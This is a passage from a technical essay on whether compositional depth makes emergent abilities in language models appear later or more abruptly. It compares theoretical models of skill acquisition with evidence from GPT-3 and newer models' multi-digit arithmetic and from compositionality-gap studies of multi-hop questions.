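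A wide spread of learning rates removes most of the sharpening. If the values of p follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.01, the chance of having learned an ability by step t, averaged over abilities, is close to t/(t + 100), a logistic curve in the logarithm of time. The ratios are therefore the same as for logistic step success rates: 81 for one ability, 24 for ten and 22 for a hundred. Learning rates also appear to be unequal in the diffusion experiment. About ten images of a large blue circle were enough for the model to start learning colour, but it learned shape only after the number of large red triangles passed a higher threshold.

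The formula also assumes that a model with all the parts can combine them. In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues trained a model on four combinations that included both values of every attribute but were not neighbours on the cube. The model drew small triangles when the code specified small circles, and further training on a missing combination did not fix this.

In the coin-flip model, P is the share of training runs that have the combined ability by time t. Each run either has an ability or lacks it, so the combined ability arrives in a single step whether n is 1 or 100. A narrow interval means that researchers can predict more precisely when the ability will arrive, not that it arrives more abruptly in any one run.

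Networks can behave similarly. In the addition experiments of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, no run succeeded on sums longer than those in training until models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (heads are the units that pass information between positions in a text). Most runs still failed at those sizes. The runs also stayed in two clusters when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous error measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split.

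### When training time can stand in for scale

A result about training time applies to model size only if the two have the same effect on the ability. The best evidence that they can have the same effect comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, for which Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. On twelve benchmarks, a small model trained for longer scored about the same as a larger one with the same pretraining loss. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that abilities also appeared at the same loss in OpenLLaMA models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

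Du and colleagues used the same training text, architecture and tokenizer throughout. They also note that pretraining loss is an average over many documents and can differ from the loss on a particular answer. The equivalence could therefore fail on an unusual task even if it holds on common benchmarks.

Training steps must also add new data to substitute for a larger data set. The diffusion models trained on the same 5,000 images in every epoch, so their training steps did not meet this condition.

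Finally, the two axes need converting. The loss scaling law for the Chinchilla models, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, is

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

If data limits one series of models and parameters limit another, increasing the data D by a factor of r has the same effect as increasing the parameter count N by a factor of r^0.82. A width of 2.9 in data therefore becomes 2.4 in parameters. This conversion would preserve the sharpening in the coin-flip formula if the other conditions hold and models learn abilities at equal and constant rates.

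### Learning in order

The coin-flip model can learn all its abilities at the same time. A model that has to finish one ability before starting the next faces a longer wait, because the separate waiting times add up. Each has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. For n abilities in order, the mean is n/p and the standard deviation is √(n(1 − p))/p. The relative spread, which is the second divided by the first, is

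√((1 − p)/n)

so it falls as 1/√n. With p = 0.01, the 10–90% interval for ten abilities runs from about 620 to 1,420 steps, a ratio of 2.3. For a hundred abilities, it runs from about 8,750 to 11,300, a ratio of 1.3. The delay is far longer than with parallel learning, which takes 454 and 682 steps to reach 90%. The interval is also longer on an ordinary time axis, but on a logarithmic axis it is narrower.

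This comes close to the hypothesis that greater depth means a more abrupt rise, but it requires the waits to be independent, similar in length, and additive. If some runs are faster than others at every stage, the differences between runs don't average out, and the relative spread stops falling. If each new ability multiplies the required scale by a random factor instead of adding a wait, the logarithms of the factors add, and the spread on a logarithmic axis grows as √n.

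Some networks learn tasks one after another. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two unrelated tasks, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the more common one. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, not ten times as long. They call this the Domino effect.

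They trace it to the optimiser, the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters. In a simplified model, plain gradient descent learned tasks in parallel, each in a time roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. With an optimiser that uses only the sign of each correction, the more common task determined nearly every update until the network had learned it. Adam, a widely used optimiser, fell between the two.

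In the simplest version of the theory, every skill takes the same time t₀ to learn and starts when the previous one is complete. The first skill goes from 10% to 90% between 0.1t₀ and 0.9t₀, a ratio of 9. The tenth goes from 10% to 90% between 9.1t₀ and 9.9t₀, a ratio of 1.09. On a logarithmic time axis, the tenth skill therefore looks much more abrupt than the first, although both took equally long to learn. The tenth skill also need not build on the other nine. The skills may only be competing for updates, so a rare but shallow skill can show the same late, sharp rise as a deep one.

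Liu and colleagues extend the theory to skills with prerequisites. If uᵢ is the part of skill i that the network has still to learn, it falls at the rate

duᵢ/dt = −η·Bᵢpᵢuᵢ / (Σpⱼuⱼ + N₀)

where pᵢ is the skill's frequency, η sets the overall speed and N₀ represents wasted updates. The factor Bᵢ holds a skill back until the network has learned its prerequisites. In a simulated chain of three skills, the model learned them in order of dependence even though the first was the rarest and the last the commonest. An experiment with sparse parity, a simple task on strings of bits, also showed a combined task taking off after its two parts.

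A network need not learn steps in the order a person would perform them. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) reports that, in three-digit addition, training on the tens digit helped a model learn the ones digit, even though the ones digit of a sum doesn't depend on the tens. Counting the steps in the school method may therefore give the wrong n for a theory of ordered learning.

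### Combining skills in text

Arora and Goyal reach a less dramatic result in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They treat language as a large collection of short texts, each requiring several randomly chosen skills. To understand "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader must work out who "they" refers to, follow the causal link and know something about demonstrations. A multiple-choice question asking who feared violence would test this understanding.

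A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that require the skill. Its competence at a k-tuple, a set of k skills, is its success rate on questions about texts that require all k.

The theory starts from loss scaling laws. The 1.61 in the Chinchilla law represents loss that is unavoidable because a writer could often have chosen a different next word. The rest is excess loss, and Arora and Goyal assume that a model's errors on the questions closely track it. They show that a model with excess loss d makes substantial mistakes on at most a fraction 2d of the texts. Since each text requires a random set of skills, only a limited number of skills can have high error rates, whichever texts contain the mistakes. This gives guarantees of the form "for at least 80% of skills, the model fails on at most 16% of the texts that require the skill".

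The guarantee extends to k-tuples when the texts are joined at random into groups of k. A group counts as wrong if any text in it is wrong, so the share of wrong groups is at most 2kd. If each text requires m skills, a group requires km, which can be viewed as m random k-tuples. The problem therefore has the same form as before, with k-tuples in place of skills and 2kd in place of 2d. If scaling reduces the excess loss from d to d/k, the bound returns to 2d, and the guaranteed performance curve for k-tuples is identical to the curve for single skills at loss d.

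Their example assumes that a tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss. A model that does reasonably well on single skills will do equally well on pairs after one tenfold increase and on 4-tuples after another. In a similar illustration, a model that has learned single skills from 10 billion tokens becomes proficient at the majority of 8-tuples with 10 trillion. With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² such combinations, so the training text cannot contain most of them.

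Here too, the transition comes later but its width doesn't change, as in the power-law formula. Halving the loss with every tenfold increase in scale corresponds to an exponent of a = 0.30, so k-tuples require k^(1/a), or about k^3.3, times the scale. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence".

Their guarantees are lower bounds, so actual performance may improve earlier or more steeply. The skills in a tuple also have no order, so k doesn't measure compositional depth.

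### Percolation

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) describe a mechanism with a genuine threshold in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. They trained a small transformer on an invented language. Its grammar determines the order of the parts of speech, and a set of constraints determines which words can go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes, and each entity has a random 15% of the properties in its class. The transformer learned to write sentences freely, to unscramble them and to write sentences containing given words. Each training step used newly generated sentences, so the number of steps measures the amount of data.

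The transformer learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, it suddenly began to choose suitable verbs for its subjects and objects. Its choice of descriptive properties began to improve steadily only after around 10,000 steps and reached 30–35% accuracy. The researchers estimate that memorised pairs of entities and properties could account for at most 20%, so the transformer must have inferred pairs it had never seen.

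Their explanation uses percolation theory, which studies how random links join separate points into large clusters. Each entity and each property is a point, and a link joins an entity to a property if they appear together in the training data. Suppose the data contains a walking man, a stoic man and a walking lawyer. The path from "lawyer" to "walk" to "man" to "stoic" supports the inference that a lawyer can be stoic. If only telephones ring in the data, no path leads from "lawyer" to "ring".

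When links are scarce, the points form many small clusters that support few inferences. Above a critical density, one cluster spreads across much of the graph. With E entities and K properties, the critical probability of a link is about √(1/(EK)), or about √(EK) links in total. For a class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, this is roughly 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs. A few new links between large clusters can allow many inferences at once. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) describes a similar finding from earlier research, in which learners who already knew two sets of relations separately quickly made many inferences between them after seeing a little evidence linking the two.

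Lubana and colleagues tested the theory by varying K, the number of descriptive properties. The theory predicts that the number of steps before the transition is proportional to √K, so four times as many properties should double the time. Accuracy on descriptive properties fitted this prediction. On the unscrambling task, however, the number of steps was proportional to K^1.5, so the transition takes eight times as long with four times as many properties. When the researchers doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They can't explain this but suspect an interaction with other things the transformer was learning. The theory therefore fits the learning of which words go together better than it fits a task that uses this knowledge.

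The curve bends sharply at the threshold but doesn't jump. Just above the threshold, the largest cluster grows in proportion to the distance from it. The bend is sharper in larger graphs, but the whole rise is no narrower. In a very large random graph with equal numbers of entities and properties, the share of connected pairs rises from 10% to 90% as the number of links grows by a factor of 2.6. With twenty properties for every entity, as in the invented language, the factor is about 8.

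### Do chained steps matter in percolation?

An inference about the stoic lawyer does follow a chain of associations, and Lubana and colleagues keep track of its length. If D is a table of the pairs in the training data, the matrix (DDᵀ)^h·D shows which pairs a path of up to 2h + 1 links can connect. But their threshold allows paths of any length, so the number of steps doesn't affect the prediction, as if additional links were no harder for a network to follow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the idea more generally. It proposes that an ability appears once the relevant regularities join into a connected component, and it doesn't account for any added difficulty of longer paths either.

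Limiting the path length brings the number of steps back in. In a large graph with M entities, M properties and an average of c links per point, paths of up to 2h + 1 links connect a share of pairs close to

1 − exp(−c^(2h+1)/M)

Going from 10% to 90% then requires c to grow by a factor of 21.9^(1/(2h+1)), which is 22 for direct links, 2.8 for paths of three links and 1.9 for paths of five. Longer paths make the rise sharper here because there are many possible paths and any one of them is enough. But the question about a film director's birth year depends on one particular chain of facts, so a model that lacks either fact can't use another path.

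Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, include prerequisites explicitly. Their skills belong to levels, and a model can acquire a skill only if it has the necessary skills at the level below. It links two skills at the same level if their underlying concepts occur together often enough in training and it has the prerequisites for both. It can combine any skills that a path connects. With an average of c links per skill, the share γ of skills in the largest cluster satisfies

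γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

This share is zero until c passes 1. A task that requires m skills from one level has an accuracy of at least γ^m. If accuracy equals this bound, c must grow 2.4-fold to raise accuracy from 10% to 90% when m is 1, and 2.3-fold when m is 10. Requiring more skills from the same level therefore barely changes the width.

Adding levels does make a difference. Suppose that each skill above the first level has one prerequisite, and that the training data would provide c links per skill at every level if no prerequisites were missing. Since both skills in a pair need their prerequisites, the second level has only cγ₁² links per skill, where γ₁ is the share for the first level. The third level depends on the second in the same way. The three levels then have these curves:

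| Level | c at 10% of skills | c at 90% of skills | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 2.56 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 2.93 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 3.05 | 1.3 |

In this model, dependence between abilities makes the transition narrower as well as later. Of these models, it gives the clearest theoretical support for the hypothesis, but its levels describe the order in which a network must learn abilities, not the steps it must carry out for each answer. For example, a network might need to learn simple words before difficult ones and still understand a difficult word in one step.

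Nayak and Varshney's simulations don't isolate the effect of prerequisites, because higher levels also require more pairs of concepts to occur together, from about one pair at the bottom level to about 1,100 at the hundredth. Tasks that draw on skills from one level improve in a single step, while tasks that mix many levels improve smoothly. If the levels fall into separate groups, accuracy can rise in several steps with plateaus between them.

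### Delay, width and predictability

As with step success rates, researchers can sometimes predict a sudden rise by measuring the parts. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the coin-flip formula gives a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ that a model has every ability after 100 steps, so tests of the combined ability would detect nothing. But the probability for each single ability is already 63%, and a researcher could use the single-ability curve to predict when the rise will come. To make a similar prediction for percolation, a researcher would need to know what structure the network is learning. Lubana and colleagues suggest testing for such structures directly, much as physicists measure specific quantities to track a change from liquid to solid.

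The table compares the models' predictions. Widths are ratios on a logarithmic axis, and the horizontal axis is scale, training time or the number of links, depending on the model.

| Model | Delay | Transition width | What a forecast requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-law product of n steps | Scale grows by n^(1/a) | Unchanged | Step success rates in small models |
| Parallel learning at equal rates (Okawa and colleagues) | Grows roughly as ln n | 22, 2.9 and 1.8 for n = 1, 10 and 100; no narrowing on a linear axis | The learning rate of a single ability |
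| Parallel learning at widely varying rates | Depends mainly on the slowest abilities | 81, 24 and 22 for n = 1, 10 and 100 in the exponential example | The rates of the slowest abilities |
| Learning in order, with independent waits | Proportional to n | 22, 2.3 and 1.3 for n = 1, 10 and 100 | The typical wait for each ability |
| Sets of k skills (Arora and Goyal) | Scale grows by k^(1/a), or tenfold per doubling of k in their example | Unchanged for guaranteed performance | Excess loss |
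| Percolation (Lubana and colleagues) | Proportional to √(EK), with no role for the number of steps | About 2.6 for equal numbers of entities and properties, about 8 for a ratio of 1 to 20 | The structure of the graph; scores below the threshold say little |
| Levels of prerequisites (Nayak and Varshney) | Later at higher levels | 2.4, 1.6 and 1.3 for levels 1, 2 and 3 in the simplified example; wider for mixed tasks | The density of links at every level |

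## Evidence from multi-digit arithmetic

Arithmetic seems well suited to testing these predictions because a computer can generate any number of problems, each with one right answer, and an extra digit seems to add an extra step. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, contains the best-known results, with arithmetic scores for all eight sizes of the model. OpenAI trained all eight on the same mix of text, so the scores show what happened when size changed and little else did. They remain useful for that comparison, although GPT-3 is more than six years old and models a twentieth of its size can now add small numbers almost perfectly.

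### GPT-3's scores by number of digits

Each prompt contained 50 solved examples and then a new question, such as "What is 98 plus 45?". The model had to give the exact answer without writing out intermediate steps. Each task had 2,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model size | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Four-digit addition | Five-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication | Two operations on one-digit numbers |
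|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 2.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| 0.35 | 4.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 2.90 | 2.15 |
| 0.76 | 3.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 2.70 | 3.90 |
| 1.3 | 4.50 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.85 | 5.75 |
| 2.7 | 8.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 6.20 |
| 6.7 | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 6.10 | 7.60 |
| 13 | 55.5 | 8.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 7.05 | 9.95 |
| 175 | 100.0 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 9.30 | 29.2 | 21.3 |

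"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes a search of GPT-3's training text to check whether the model had memorised the answers. The search found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test. GPT-3's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

The last column is the only one whose questions explicitly chain operations. In (2 × 4) × 6, the second multiplication uses the result of the first, so the depth is two although every number has one digit. The largest model did worse on these questions than on four-digit addition. But a model that always answered 0 would get about 9% of them right, so the scores of the seven smaller models may reflect little more than guessing. The column therefore shows late improvement but can't show how steep it was.

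### Comparing slopes on the double-log plot

On the double-log plot, the lines for different digit counts should have equal slopes if extra digits only delay the rise, and longer sums should have steeper lines if extra digits sharpen it. For three-digit addition, the scores of 0.90%, 8.40% and 80.4% at 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters correspond to heights of 1.55, 0.91 and −1.52. Dividing each drop in height by the increase in ln N gives slopes of magnitude 0.97 and 0.93.

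The standard example of an abrupt jump is therefore close to a straight line over its last three points. Extending the line through the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter scores gives a forecast of 82% for the largest model, which actually scored 80.4%. The forecast is rough, because the 6.7-billion-parameter model got only 18 questions right. It also depends on having the 13-billion-parameter model. A line through the smallest model and the 6.7-billion-parameter one has a slope of 0.08 and gives a forecast of under 3%.

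The same calculation for the other digit counts, and for the subtraction scores in the same appendix, gives these slopes:

| Digits | Addition, 6.7 to 13 billion | Addition, 13 to 175 billion | Subtraction, 6.7 to 13 billion | Subtraction, 13 to 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.94 | More than 2 | 1.70 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 5 | None | 0.45 | None | None |

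Some slopes are missing because a score of zero or 100% has no finite height on the plot. The lower limit of 2 for two-digit addition allows for the few errors that a test of 2,000 questions could have missed. Two-digit multiplication has slopes of 0.08 and 0.30.

The slopes get gentler as the numbers get longer, which is the opposite of what sharpening predicts. Addition keeps this order with one solved example in the prompt or with none, but subtraction doesn't. From 13 to 175 billion parameters, the slope for subtraction is steeper with three digits than with two, both with one example (0.94 against 0.66) and with none (0.68 against 0.51). For addition with 50 examples, chance variation in which questions were chosen can't explain the differences between two, three and four digits over that interval. It could explain the difference between four and five digits, since the 13-billion-parameter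 model got only one five-digit sum right. The four-digit slope from 6.7 to 13 billion could easily be zero or twice as large, because the smaller model got only three sums right and the larger one eight.

Even the results for addition don't show that longer sums have wider transitions. Over any range of model sizes, longer sums are on a lower part of their curve, and these curves get steeper as models grow. The slope for two-digit addition is only 0.15 up to 6.7 billion parameters, then 1.94. Four-digit addition may steepen in the same way at a model size that OpenAI did not train.

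Comparing similar ranges of accuracy is fairer. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 12% to 56% as the model grew 1.9-fold. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% over a 13-fold increase in size, and if it rose in a straight line, going from 12% to 56% took a fourfold increase. Straight lines with these slopes would have transition widths of about 5 for two digits and 27 for three. But there was no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the three-digit rise could have happened within a much narrower range of sizes.

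The results for different digit counts are also not independent evidence, because they all come from the same eight training runs. The lines for two and three digits both bend at 6.7 billion parameters. If an extra digit only delayed the improvement, the three-digit line would bend at a larger model size. One unusually weak model at 6.7 billion, or an unusually strong one at 13 billion, would bend every line at the same size.

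The delay itself is much clearer. Accuracy was 8.9% on two-digit sums at 2.7 billion parameters, 8.4% on three-digit sums at 13 billion and 9.3% on five-digit sums at 175 billion. Reaching similar accuracy thus took a model about five times as large for three digits as for two, and 13 times as large for five digits as for three. The product formula, with one step per column and an exponent of 0.93, predicts factors of only 1.5 and 1.7.

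Adding digits to a sum evidently does more than add columns of the same difficulty. If the largest model's 80.4% on three-digit sums came from three independent columns, it got each column right 93% of the time. At that rate, it would have scored 75% on four digits and 70% on five, but it scored 25.5% and 9.3%. GPT-3's tokens can each cover several digits, so longer numbers may also be harder for it to split into columns. Either way, longer sums change both the number of steps and their difficulty, and the slopes can't separate the two effects.

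### What rescoring the answers showed

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument about scoring on models from the same family. In early 2023, outside researchers had access to four sizes, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, the models had to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy on both tasks followed the familiar pattern, staying flat as model size increased and then jumping late.

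The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size, and the distance grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. The researchers also generated larger test sets, on which every model's exact-match accuracy was above chance, and each extra digit in the answer reduced that accuracy by about the same factor.

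The formula predicts a near-geometric fall for a model of fixed size when the success rates being multiplied are similar, so the observed fall supports it. The pattern doesn't hold for longer inputs. In the 2020 table, the largest model's addition score changed by a factor of 0.80 from two digits to three, 0.32 from three to four, and 0.36 from four to five. The experiment also can't be used to measure a transition width, since it included no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap.

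Berti and colleagues also point out that the edit-distance curves are irregular in places, and that Schaeffer and colleagues offer no statistical test of the match between their formula and the data. They object to the logarithmic vertical axis in the plots of the larger tests, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look no bigger than a rise from 0.1% to 1%. That is a fair complaint about steepness, but a logarithmic axis is the right choice for showing that small models were already improving.

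*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had earlier found steady improvement underlying the jump. The loss on the correct answers to arithmetic questions fell smoothly as models grew. The paper also describes stages in what the models could do. When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, very small models gave little probability to either correct answer, and larger ones favoured George Washington for both. Only still larger models distinguished the two questions. Loss can therefore fall smoothly while models' answers change qualitatively.

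The survey by Berti and colleagues cites four tasks on which Wei and colleagues found sharp rises in performance even with partial credit: an arithmetic task that the survey calls "module arithmetic", naming chemical elements, translating from French to English, and writing words in the phonetic alphabet. These results suggest that scoring does not fully explain the jumps. They give little support to the idea that compositional depth predicts them, because naming an element from its atomic number takes a single retrieval.

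### Digits and carries

Digit count is also a weak indicator of a sum's depth, because long carry chains are rare. With random digits, a carry passes through at least one column whose digits add up to nine in 4.5% of two-digit sums, 9% of three-digit sums, 13% of four-digit sums and 17% of five-digit sums. If GPT-3 had failed every five-digit sum with such a chain and no others, it would have scored 83%. It scored 9.3%, so long carry chains cannot account for most of its failures.

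*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) more directly separates the effects of length and carrying. It compares three versions of a model from different stages of post-training, the training that follows learning to predict text. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, but among problems with the same number of digits, it did not fall steadily as the longest carry chain grew.

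In a controlled set of problems, accuracy was highest, at 96.8–100%, when a carry ran through every digit. It was lowest, at 65.6–73.8%, on problems that appeared to have a long carry chain but didn't. Long runs of carries may be easy because they follow a recognisable pattern, as in 9999 + 1. Some prompts in this experiment let the model write out its steps, so the scores don't measure latent reasoning alone. The three model versions also differ in training, not size, so they can't show whether longer chains have steeper scaling curves.

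Pretrained models may not work through the columns in order. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) studied four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned only from ordinary pretraining. They got 98.5–100% of simple additions right without writing out steps, and they processed the units, tens and hundreds along separate internal pathways. Three of the four use tokens that can hold several digits, so their input was not already split into single digits. If a model computes most columns in parallel, an extra column adds work without adding much depth.

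Other research finds less orderly methods. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) describes earlier work that found pretrained models relying on heuristics about ranges, with no component dedicated to passing on carries. One part of the network might respond when a number lies between 200 and 300, for example, and another when the answer should fall within a certain range. Many such rough clues can together identify an answer without adding column by column. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) likewise found that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, did not use one general method of addition across different digit counts.

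The number of steps in the school method of multiplication is a poor guide to which digits of an answer a language model will find hard. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) tested two Llama 2 models on 592 × 392, which equals 232,064. Both confidently predicted the first digit, 2. In the school method, that digit comes last and depends on all the earlier steps, but rounding the problem to 600 × 400 is enough to find it. The models were often less reliable on the last digit of such products, even though in this example it requires only 2 × 2.

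### Arithmetic without written steps in 2025 and 2026

Newer models can add much longer numbers, but their accuracy still falls with length. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked several models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add random numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer, with 100 sums of each length. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model except a version of Gemini that could run code, and most models were already making a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Some of these models can reason privately before they reply, so they may have worked through intermediate steps despite the instruction to write only the answer.

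Depth is unlikely to explain these mistakes either. In a random 100-digit sum, there is only about a 4% chance that any carry passes through three or more columns. But the model has to line up 100 columns and write about 100 digits, and an error in any of them can make the answer fail an exact match.

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) controlled private reasoning by turning it off or setting it to the minimum. It counted an answer as right if the first 15 significant digits were correct. Under these conditions, the seven models scored as follows:

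| Model | Reasoning | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | Off | 74.6% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 72.2% | 13.6% |
| Kimi K2 | Off | 70.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | Off | 64.4% | 18.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Off | 50.0% | 15.6% |

The best model at addition was not the best at multiplication, and the scores for multiplication were much closer together.

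Multiplication has nonetheless improved a good deal. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems for each combination of number lengths, without forbidding it to show its working. GPT-4 solved 97% of problems with two two-digit numbers, 60% with two three-digit numbers, 6% with two four-digit numbers and none with two five-digit numbers. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), by July 2026 most models solved over 90% of three-digit multiplications with no reasoning, but frontier models still could not solve five-digit ones unless they wrote out steps.

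The two extra digits add steps, but not enough to explain so steep a fall. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by the school method takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25. If models got each product right independently at a constant rate and made no other errors, 90% accuracy on three digits would imply about 75% on five. As with GPT-3's sums, either each step must be harder in longer problems, or models must solve short problems by a method that doesn't extend to long ones.

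The way a problem is written can matter as much as its length. Satariyan and colleagues trained small networks to multiply four-digit numbers without written intermediate steps. Putting a space between the digits raised accuracy from 1% to 89%, even though it changed neither the number of digits nor the carries.

These recent scores don't form a scaling curve, because they compare models from different developers with different training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* also uses nested expressions, which may be better material for one. An example is ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % means the remainder after division. It has four operations but a depth of only three, because the two inner operations don't depend on each other. A researcher could change the depth by rearranging the brackets, while keeping the number of operations and the size of the numbers fixed.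 That isn't possible when depth is changed by adding digits to a sum.

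## Evidence from multi-hop questions and the compositionality gap

Factual questions have an advantage over sums because a researcher can ask about each step separately. If a model answers both hops of the film question correctly but gets the combined question wrong, missing knowledge is not the obvious explanation.

### Measuring the gap

The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those whose separate hops it gets right. Suppose a model answers 100 two-hop questions about films, and also answers the two single-hop questions behind each of them:

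| | Combined question right | Combined question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hops right | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| At least one hop wrong | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The model gets both hops right for 60 questions but fails the combined version of 24 of them, so the compositionality gap is 24/60, or 40%. The other 40 questions don't count toward the gap, and the four right answers among them probably come from guesses or shortcuts.

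A model's accuracy can improve while its compositionality gap stays the same. Suppose a smaller model gets both hops right for 60 of 100 questions, a larger model does so for 90, and both have a gap of 40%. The larger model then answers 54 of the combined questions correctly, up from 36. It answers more single-hop questions correctly but is no better at combining the answers. Dividing the failures by all 100 questions would be misleading, because the result would rise from 24% to 36% and make the larger model look worse at combining them.

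Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022. To answer a question in their dataset, Compositional Celebrities, a model has to work out where a celebrity was born and then recall something about that place. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) uses 6,547 of these questions, of 14 types, with 117 countries as the intermediate answers. Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes and, according to *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), found a considerable gap that did not shrink as the models grew.

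The simplest form of the product formula cannot explain the compositionality gap. If a model is certain to get each hop right, the product of the two success rates is one, so there should be no gap at any model size.

Part of the gap could come from how researchers check the hops, since one right answer doesn't prove that a model reliably knows a fact. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of answering any single-hop question correctly on each attempt. Even if it has already answered both hops correctly once, the product formula predicts only 64% accuracy on the combined question. The measured gap would then be 36%, even though the model has no particular trouble combining facts.

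*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on questions about dates and the order of events. A model had to answer each sub-question correctly, as in the usual check, and also answer consistently when each underlying fact was phrased in several ways. The stricter check removed 15–44% of the cases that the usual check would have accepted. But the overall failure rate fell by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unreliable knowledge explained only a small part of the failures.

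The product formula can still describe the results if it includes another factor for joining the facts:

A = q₁ · q₂ · j

Here q₁ and q₂ are the success rates on the separate hops, and j is the chance that the model combines them successfully. When the model knows both facts reliably, the gap is 1 − j. Including j makes the formula fit, but researchers can then no longer predict two-hop accuracy from single-hop tests alone.

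The scaling curve also depends on j, the share of two-hop questions a model answers correctly when it knows both facts. If j stays at 60% while accuracy on the individual hops approaches 100%, two-hop accuracy levels off at 60%, so the curve has no transition width. If j improves, but more slowly than knowledge of the facts, it makes the curve more gradual, as the slowest-improving step in any chain does.

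### Does the gap shrink in larger models?

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that the compositionality gap shrinks slowly as models grow. In the Llama 3 family it fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, and in OLMo 2 it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. Each increase in size brought a smaller improvement than the one before, and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter Llama model showed no improvement over the 70-billion-parameter one.

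Press and colleagues asked full questions in ordinary English, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick gave the model ten solved examples, each only an input and an output, such as a book title and its author's birth year. They then gave it a new input and scored the output by exact match. The model had to infer the relation from the examples, so some failures may come from misidentifying the task rather than from being unable to combine the facts.

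They also tested a wider variety of tasks, 18 in all, and compared model sizes on four of them, with 100 examples each: translating a word's opposite into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, finding the capital of the country where a park is, and finding the birth year of a book's author. Only the last two require two factual retrievals. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across the 18 tasks. The different trends with size could therefore come from the questions, the prompts or the newer models.

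Improvement is gradual on the double-log plot. Among combined questions whose hops Llama 3 knew, the share it answered correctly rose from 28% to 61% over a 405-fold increase in size. The slope is about 0.16, compared with 0.93 for GPT-3's three-digit addition between 13 and 175 billion parameters. At Llama 3's slope, going from 10% to 90% would require a model roughly 300 million times larger. For OLMo 2, the slope is 0.20 and the factor is about five million. These figures are unreliable as forecasts, especially since averaging four unlike tasks makes a curve more gradual, but they give no sign of a sudden improvement in joining facts.

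The set of questions used to calculate the gap also changes with model size. Larger models know more obscure facts, so the calculation includes more questions about them. If these facts are harder to combine, the gap on any fixed set of questions would shrink faster than it does in the published figures.

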